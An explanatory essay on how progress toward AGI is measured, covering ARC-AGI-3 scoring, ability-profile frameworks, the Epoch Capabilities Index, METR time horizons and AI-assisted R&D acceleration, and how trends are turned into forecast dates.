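ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the static puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and carry out a plan.

Legg and Hutter had noticed a related problem in animal research. An experimenter can't tell a rat what the task is, so a rat that fails may not have understood the goal, or may have been unable to reach it. ARC-AGI-3 includes this ambiguity on purpose, because ARC Prize counts setting one's own goals as part of intelligence. The drawback is that a low score doesn't show which of the four steps went wrong.

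An in-house studio designed the games, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes several checks on them. To test whether two games were distinct, the designers looked for a single program that solved both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the games were probably too similar. This test is a rough, practical version of the program-length idea in Chollet's definition. The designers also wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except in the easy opening levels, which they allowed players to win by luck.

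Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently, so practice on the public games should help less than it did in earlier versions.

About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it. The statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 is based on this rule. It means that each game was solved by at least two people, not that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games, which add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another.

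### How the score works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline. The baseline is the median among the people who completed that level, or the slower of the middle two when their number is even. For each completed level:

level score = (baseline actions ÷ system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Squaring heavily penalizes extra actions. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Each game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number because later levels demand more understanding. The final result is the average over all games.

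Suppose a game has five levels (real games have at least six), each with a baseline of 10 actions. An agent completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck.

| Level | Actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

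The last column adds up to 1.6875 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 1.6875 ÷ 15, or 11.25%. The game score is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed, which here is (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. The agent would have reached that cap by matching the baseline on all three levels it completed. An agent that finished all five levels with twice the baseline number of actions would score only 25%, less than one that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck.

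*ARC-AGI-3* gives two different maximum scores for a single level. The maximum is 115% in the text, but the equation applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which allows 1.3225. ARC Prize's current documentation says that a level can receive "at most 1.15", so the 115% figure is probably correct.

The difference affects only systems that beat the baseline. Suppose an agent earns the maximum on the first four levels of the game above. It could then take 11 actions on the last level under the documented rule, or 16 under the equation, and still score 100% for the game.

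Soon after launch, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median. Under the old baseline, one lucky choice by the second-best player could set a standard that later players had no fair chance of meeting. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115% at the same time. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

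### Objections to the tests

A forum user, momom2, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" basically p-hacking, meaning that ARC Prize chose its statistics to get a striking result. The human figure comes from people who succeeded, while the AI figure includes every failure and a squared penalty for slowness. The 42% completion rate supports the complaint about the human figure.

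The second half is weaker, because slowness can't explain why the first scores were so low. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any completed level earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so it completed at most an eighth of the levels, by weight. The gap between people and machines was real in March 2026, though smaller than the scores of "100%" and "<1%" suggest.

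Momom2 also objects that the score can't show superhuman performance, since it stops at 100%. That is true of the headline number, but the action counts can show it. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

Another problem with counting actions is that it leaves out other resources. *ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computing power and risk, and describes combining them all into one number as an "opinionated decision". Reasoning between moves doesn't count under this rule, so a model can try out thousands of plans internally, make one good move and look highly efficient. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted. One argument for the method is that an action means the same thing for a person and a machine, whereas a dollar of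 wages isn't equivalent to a dollar of computing. ARC Prize also plots cost next to the score on its leaderboard.

The omission of priors is harder to defend, given Chollet's definition. The tests require only core knowledge, but they can't stop a model from having more. Language models are trained on vast amounts of text and code, including descriptions of many games, and the score doesn't adjust for this. Hidden games prevent developers from preparing for particular rules, but they don't answer Joscha Bach's objection about how much training the models need.

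Efficiency also mattered less than ARC Prize had expected. Before launch, its staff thought AI systems might solve the games but need far more exploration than people. Instead, they found a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in the leading models. Once a model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. For these models, counting completed levels would have provided much of the same information.

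The tasks are also narrow, since they all take place on a coloured grid with fixed rules and a definite way to win. Learning a language, a trade or how to get along with new colleagues involves none of these simplifications. ARC Prize can reply that the narrowness is deliberate, because richer tasks would let in the cultural knowledge that the tests are meant to exclude. But Chollet's own standard was skill acquisition across a broad range of tasks. A high score shows that a system can learn unfamiliar grid games quickly, but extending that conclusion to learning in general requires a further argument.

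ARC Prize accepts much of this. It said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this in September 2026 when Astra reached 99.9%, though it called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation. This position is consistent if failing a test is stronger evidence than passing it. A system that learns as efficiently as people do should be able to pass any test that people find easy, so failing one is strong evidence that it doesn't yet learn that efficiently. Passing shows that the system has overcome one known shortcoming, but others may remain.

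This makes the series better at showing that AGI has not arrived than at showing how far away it is. ARC Prize says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and humans, and it writes a new test whenever models close the gap on the old one. Scores on each new version start near zero, so a fall from 99.9% on one test to 1% on the next wouldn't mean that models had got worse. By this logic, the series ends when nobody can find tasks that people learn easily and machines don't. That endpoint is clear, but nobody knows how many more versions it will take to reach it.

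### What ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test

The next version is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, citing the foundation's 4 December results, that this version will address the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. ARC Prize said in September that it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version then makes further improvements.

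Invention will be harder to score than puzzles or games. A grid puzzle has a known answer and a game has a winning state, but someone must judge whether an invention is new and good. Invention also fits poorly with the principle behind the series, which ARC Prize sums up as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". Most people can learn a small game in a few minutes, but few could invent something important in a 90-minute session. ARC Prize will have to find a kind of invention that ordinary people can do easily, or compare machines with unusually inventive people.

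## The view that progress is a profile of human abilities

A system can learn unfamiliar grid games quickly but fail to retain its user's name from one day to the next. Some researchers therefore want to test many mental abilities separately, compare each with human performance, and report the results side by side. Psychologists often describe people this way, with a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of a single IQ score.

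### The 2012 roadmap

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) set out an early version of the idea. The article grew out of an October 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, and its twelve authors included Goertzel and Joscha Bach. They thought human intelligence was too varied for a fine-grained measure of AGI, so they settled for the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's broad goal of a system that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do.

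One proposed map of the route to artificial general intelligence follows child development. One axis shows Jean Piaget's stages of thinking, from an infant's grasping to an adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The other shows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and from the tools of their culture. Tests serve as milestones between birth and adulthood.

Adams and colleagues also listed 14 areas of competence: perception, actuation (moving and using tools), memory, reasoning, attention, learning, planning, motivation, emotion, social interaction, communication, modelling oneself and others, building and creation, and dealing with quantities. They called the list intuitive rather than rigorous. It was meant to stop researchers from picking a test environment first and then choosing only the tasks that suit it. Adams and colleagues saw an advantage in RoboCup,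 a football contest for robots, because many teams used the same hardware, but they judged the task too narrow for measuring AGI.

To discourage systems built for one test, they adapted a set of conditions from the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray. The environment must be open, so that a system can't rely on a fixed library of objects and events. Tasks should be varied and new, and developers may not reprogram the system for each one. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, would fail that last condition. They compared the extensive reprogramming it would have needed for insurance work to brain surgery on a person who has to learn a new kind of task.

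The roadmap describes seven scenarios, each combining tasks with an environment. In one, a system learns a wide range of video games, including some its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and a controller. Testers record its scores and how long it takes to learn. ARC Prize built something similar 14 years later. Another scenario puts a robot or virtual child in a preschool with blocks, balls and people to talk to, where testers can use psychologists' tests for young children. A third follows the school reading curriculum up to judging an author's purpose and fairness.

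Adams and colleagues deliberately left the competencies unordered because any fixed order would have favoured one group of researchers. Robotics researchers tended to start with perception and movement, while researchers who favoured logic started with language and inference. Without an order, the roadmap cannot be used to decide whether a robot that sees well is further along than a program that reasons well. Adams and colleagues also repeated a warning from Laird and Wray that a design meeting some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the rest without losing what it already has, so a system that meets part of the list may not be a step toward one that meets all of it.

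*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) added a scale that treats capability and generality as separate dimensions and defines stages by the percentile of human performance a system reaches. But Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, point out that defining the stages did not provide a way to measure how far a given system is from matching human abilities.

### Ten domains and one score

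Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of factor analysis. In this method, researchers give many tests to many people, look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and treat each group as a sign of an underlying ability. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

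Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores in ten domains to get a total they call the AGI Score. Each domain is worth up to ten points, so that breadth counts. They leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators.

| Domain | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
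| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, induction, planning, other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 |
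| Visual processing | perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | quick reading, arithmetic, reactions | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The profile is more informative than the 30-point rise. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. The scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't change.

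The storage tests use tasks that most people find easy. A tester might ask the system to name someone it met yesterday, or to lay out a balance sheet in a format discussed earlier in the week. For retrieval, one question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that there was no such campaign. GPT-5 scored zero on avoiding made-up answers of this kind.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify what a system must be able to do and let testers use the best evaluations available at the time, so these examples aren't a fixed exam. They usually treat a good score on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and recommend rephrasing questions to catch systems that have trained on close copies. This flexibility should make the definition last longer than an ordinary benchmark, but people have to do the grading, and they may disagree.

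It also means that new models do not automatically get a score. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used their figures for the frontier model. The 57% score is therefore more than a year out of date.

Success on one benchmark can add little to a profile's total score. Hendrycks and colleagues count ARC Prize's puzzles as tests of on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already scored seven out of ten. Even if the later near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 justified full marks for reasoning, they would raise the total only from 57% to 60%.

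### What an average hides

Suppose a hypothetical System A scores 100% in nine domains and 10% in long-term memory storage, while System B scores 80% in all ten. Ways to combine each system's scores include the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, and the harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Low scores reduce the harmonic mean more than the geometric mean.

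| Way of combining the scores | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 91% | 80% |
| Geometric mean | 79% | 80% |
| Harmonic mean | 53% | 80% |
| Lowest score | 10% | 80% |

A scores well ahead on the ordinary average. That ranking would be fair if people used these systems for ten separate jobs that each needed one ability, since A would do nine of them perfectly. But assisting with a month-long project takes most of the abilities together, and A would keep forgetting what the project was about.

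Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to a high-performance engine, with overall intelligence as the horsepower. A badly defective part limits the horsepower however good the other parts are, an idea close to cognitive synergy. Their total score has no such limit, because full marks in mathematics can make up for having no memory. They acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

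Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to build the engine's behaviour into the number itself, using a family of averages:

score(p) = (average of sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score in domain i, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, 0 the geometric mean, and −1 the harmonic mean. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (one point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4's to 7%. GPT-5's score goes from about double GPT-4's to more than triple.

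A weakness of the stricter number is that it depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with one hundredth would raise that to about 39%, even though nobody can measure the difference between those two memory scores.

Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because the percentages have different units, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how closely they match.

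### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues published a framework in March 2026 that has no total. They thought earlier proposals, including those of Chollet and Hendrycks, didn't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. Eight of their ten faculties are basic:

- perception, or taking in information from the surroundings
- generation, or producing text, speech, movements and other actions
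- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and managing one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching strategy

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once. The hypothesis is that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

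The testing protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty as far as possible, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Second, the human sample does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Third, testers plot the system's percentile in each faculty as a profile.

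A system at the 70th percentile of the human sample for reasoning did better than 70% of the people tested, whereas a score of seven out of ten could be above or below a typical adult's. The AGI Score instead sets 100% at the level of a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain, which many educated people would presumably not reach.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system above the human median in all ten faculties to do well in many real-world settings. This standard is stricter than it sounds. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real share is larger, but it must still be well below half. An AI could therefore miss the standard and still have a better all-round profile than most people.

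They also want the profile to show uncertainty, because a model can give very different answers to the same question and a task may not isolate the faculty it is supposed to test. The profiles in their paper describe three imaginary systems. They couldn't yet draw reliable profiles of real systems, because good tests were missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the existing good tests were public.

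### What the Kaggle competition produced

To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind and Kaggle invited the public to design tests for those four faculties and for executive functions. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes, with submissions open from 17 March to 16 April 2026.

Turn Bench, one of the winners in the executive functions track, is a set of simple games that zxsimon built with a partner and describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and a good player changes plans in response. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, but concluded "I must finish what I started"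 and kept building.

In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but kept testing the alternatives until about turn 13, when the game reversed the rules. The model then failed to explore again. A single win rate would not show how this failure differed from Haiku's.

Turn Bench falls far short of the protocol it was meant to serve. All five human testers found its battle games trivial, which suggests that people find them easy, but five testers are too few to place a model on a percentile scale. zxsimon also worries that a score reflects the wording of the prompt as well as the model's ability, and says Turn Bench doesn't closely resemble real use or show that its results hold under different prompts.

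Metacognition is also hard to test because a model can report a confidence level that has no effect on what it does. zxsimon considered using bets instead. Suppose a model gains one point for a right answer, loses three for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. To maximise its average score, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, so its choices reveal its confidence. This assumes the model is trying to maximise its score.

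The results came out on 1 June, according to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, which measures whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The piece also relays complaints from an online forum that another grand-prize entry was obviously AI-written. Such an entry could still contain a sound test, but the complaint shows why the protocol includes an independent check. Turning the competition's candidate tests into human-referenced profiles also requires the large samples.

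Google DeepMind has since launched a separate test of reliability. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) introduced its 544 prompts in November. The test is meant to show whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). An ability profile can miss unreliability. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time looks excellent on average, but it has only about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row.

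### Do human categories fit machines?

Factor analysis finds abilities by looking at how people differ, and machines may not differ in the same ways. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some parts of human cognition won't matter for AI and that AI systems will have abilities people lack. Language models already take in text without seeing letters or hearing words, so it isn't obvious whether they are "reading" in the sense used in human tests. zxsimon, who built a test of machine cognition, still finds it odd to say that language models have cognitive abilities at all.

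The two lists of ten also differ, though both teams drew on research into human cognition. Mathematics and speed are each worth a tenth of the AGI Score. Google DeepMind's list has no separate faculty for mathematics, and it excludes speed because hardware and network connections affect it, although the team still wants testers to measure speed. Metacognition and attention are faculties on DeepMind's list but not domains in the AGI Score. A chatbot that cannot control a body loses no points under the AGI Score, but the DeepMind framework includes motor control under generation.

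Burnell and colleagues reply that the faculties on their list describe what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. This is a good defence of the list as a checklist. If AGI means having the breadth of human ability, a system that can't retain new information falls short, however it works internally. Testing each ability directly also avoids Goertzel's problem with verbal analogies, which is that skill at them predicts many other abilities in people but none in a program.

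The defence is weaker when someone uses the profile to estimate how much work remains. A low score shows what a system can't do, but not how hard the gap will be to fix, because it might have several causes or share one with another low score. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap, since advanced mathematics needs reasoning and following a film needs sight, hearing and working memory.

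### Who decides how much each ability counts

Even when all categories have equal weight, the choice of categories affects how much each ability counts. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces a list of 16 broad human abilities in which storing and retrieving long-term memories count as one ability. The AGI Score treats them as two domains, so long-term memory gets twice the weight. Merging them and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

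The weights inside each domain are also debatable. Recognising speech is worth four points, twice as many as deduction. Planning is worth one point, the same as musical judgment. A researcher who thinks planning is central to general intelligence would give it more weight and get a very different total from the same test results.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable. No weighting of the ten domains would put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 scored at least as high in every domain. But the weighting does change how far GPT-5 appears to be from AGI. With the other nine domains weighted equally, GPT-5 would score 63% if memory storage didn't count and 44% if it made up 30% of the total.

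A profile with no overall score avoids weighting the faculties against one another, but testers must still combine many task results into a score for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues suggest adding up the results or using item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Statistics can show which questions separate strong systems from weak ones, but testers have to judge for themselves whether remembering a face should count as much as remembering a fact.

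### When tools make up for a weak ability

A language model can make up for a poor memory by searching the web or rereading a long record of earlier work, much as a forgetful person might keep a diary. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. Developers use a model's context window, the text it can take in at once, as a substitute for lasting memory. This is expensive and can overload the model's attention, and the researchers think it won't work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. Web search compensates for unreliable recall, but it doesn't help the model build up a store of its own experiences.

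Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest. Even if they could, the model's score alone wouldn't show how the product behaves. The human brain also has specialised parts. But they acknowledge that testing the whole system makes a model seem more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can look up historical events, a history quiz tests its ability to search, not its memory. Giving the human participants the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the quiz still doesn't test memory.

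The same system could therefore get a low memory score under one approach and a high one under the other. Testers could learn more by running both versions and making the tasks longer. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a system that relies on notes and search should keep up with people over an afternoon but fall behind over several weeks. If it also kept up over several weeks, its lack of humanlike memory would be a much smaller obstacle than you would expect from the zero in its profile.

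## The view that trends across many benchmarks show progress

A single test covers only a short stretch of AI's history. A model from 2021 would presumably score close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, and current models get nearly full marks on MMLU, so neither test can show how far AI has come since 2021. Profiles of abilities could in principle cover the whole period, but Hendrycks and colleagues have scored only two models.

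Forecasters who work from trends combine many tests because any one benchmark may leak, saturate or reward an odd skill. If forty benchmarks have different faults, the faults should partly cancel out, and a steady rise across most of them is hard to explain unless the models are getting better at something the tests have in common. But combining tests doesn't remove faults they share. If developers train their models for benchmarks in general, for example, all the scores rise together.

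### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The best-known combined measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index links these benchmarks through models that have been tested on more than one of them. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and resembles item-response theory, which Burnell and colleagues suggest for scoring each faculty.

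Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes the difficulty.

Epoch's example uses two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models better when they are close to its difficulty, but its scores approach 100% sooner. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

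An invented example shows how the index can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not taken | 50% |

If we set Model A at 130, Test 1 also has a difficulty of 130, because Model A scored 50% on it. By the formula, Model B's 88% on Test 1 puts it 20 points higher, at 150. Model B scored 27% on Test 2, which puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 160. Model C scored 50% on Test 2, so it is also at 160, 30 points ahead of Model A.

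The comparison depends on Model B. If its developer had trained it specially for Test 2 and it had scored 50%, Test 2 would appear to have a difficulty of 150, and Model C's estimated capability would drop 10 points without any change in its performance. The real index has many models linking its benchmarks, which reduces the effect of such errors. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and it includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

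Epoch doesn't use release dates or computing power in the calculation, so the rise over time comes from the scores and isn't built into the method.

The index's units are arbitrary because Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that absolute values are meaningless by themselves. The scale has no maximum, and no point on it represents AGI. The index can therefore show that one model is ahead of another, or that progress has sped up or slowed down, but not that a model is, for example, 80% of the way to AGI.

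A broad index is also harder for a specialised system to top. Epoch warns that such a system may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. This partly addresses Goertzel and Wigmore's worry about specialised programs, at least while nobody builds a model for all the benchmarks at once. Epoch acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and may publish only their best results. To limit selective reporting, it runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards.

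### The trend up to late 2026

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of models that set a new record at release. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the record has risen by about 14 points a year. The line for models without this kind of reasoning rises by only 6 points a year.

Individual scores are less certain than the trend line. Claude Fable 5's score of about 162, for example, has a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which is almost half a year of progress at the current rate. A new model's lead of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that it is more capable.

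In November, Epoch's newsletter reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the 169 of GPT-6 Astra. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 occasions since March 2023 on which the record passed from one company to another, so the trend doesn't reflect the fortunes of a single developer. Neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra, the other model at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for its own employees' work, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

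The new record is a small test of the trend. Epoch's trend line, based on data from 1 September, reached 168.0 on 12 November, with a 90% chance that the next record model would score between 164.5 and 174.1. Fable 5.2 scored six points above the line, at the top of that range, which is about five months of progress at 14 points a year. The comparison is approximate because Epoch re-estimates every score when it adds new results, but it suggests that either the model is unusually strong or the trend has steepened again.

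### How METR measures a time horizon

A second trend is easier to picture because its unit is time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR first pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks as quickly as they can. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable measurements, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

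The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve, like the one in Epoch's index, to its successes and failures. A simple version is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, k is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a horizon of two hours and a steepness of 0.6. It should succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. For someone who needs reliable work, the 80% horizon is more relevant, and it would be only about 24 minutes.

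The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long a task would take a person new to the project, such as a freelancer, because METR's tasks have to be self-contained. Models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

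*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, which showed that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time depends on both the version and the starting year.

| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
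|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(For the first row, METR kept the old estimates for the three oldest models.)

The ECI gives a similar rate of progress. Epoch noted that, when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, that would be 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. The agreement is reassuring, but the two measures aren't independent because they cover many of the same models.

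In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in the new version, at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. By May, METR had reached the limit of what its tasks could measure. It added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR can locate the 50% point only if a model fails enough tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. It can therefore show that the strongest models have long horizons, but it cannot reliably estimate their length.

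In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR used less detailed data to check whether the trend holds outside software, including in self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a horizon of a day in one occupation and a few minutes in another. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, without clear instructions or automatic scoring, and such tasks make up much of most jobs.

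### Measuring acceleration inside Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR used a combined index to assess whether AI was speeding up its own development. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

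The estimated speed-up depends on choices in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for why the 1.4 figure was lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

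Explaining the cause was harder still. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, but thought other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. A trend line can show that the pace has changed, but the 80% estimate comes from interviews and internal data. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

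METR also used this access to judge a safety claim. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A trend can be useful for a decision like this even if it doesn't give a date for AGI, because the company only needs to know whether the pace has passed a limit it set beforehand.

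### From a trend to a date

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose a target, a starting point and a rate. For time horizons, the calculation is:

date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

Opus 4.5 started from 320 minutes in late November 2025. A target of one month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, is about 31 times longer, which takes almost exactly five doublings. At the doubling time since 2019, a model would reach the target in July 2028. The doubling time since 2023 gives September 2027, and the one since 2024 gives February 2027. All three dates come from the same version of the same test and differ only because of the start year used to calculate the doubling time.

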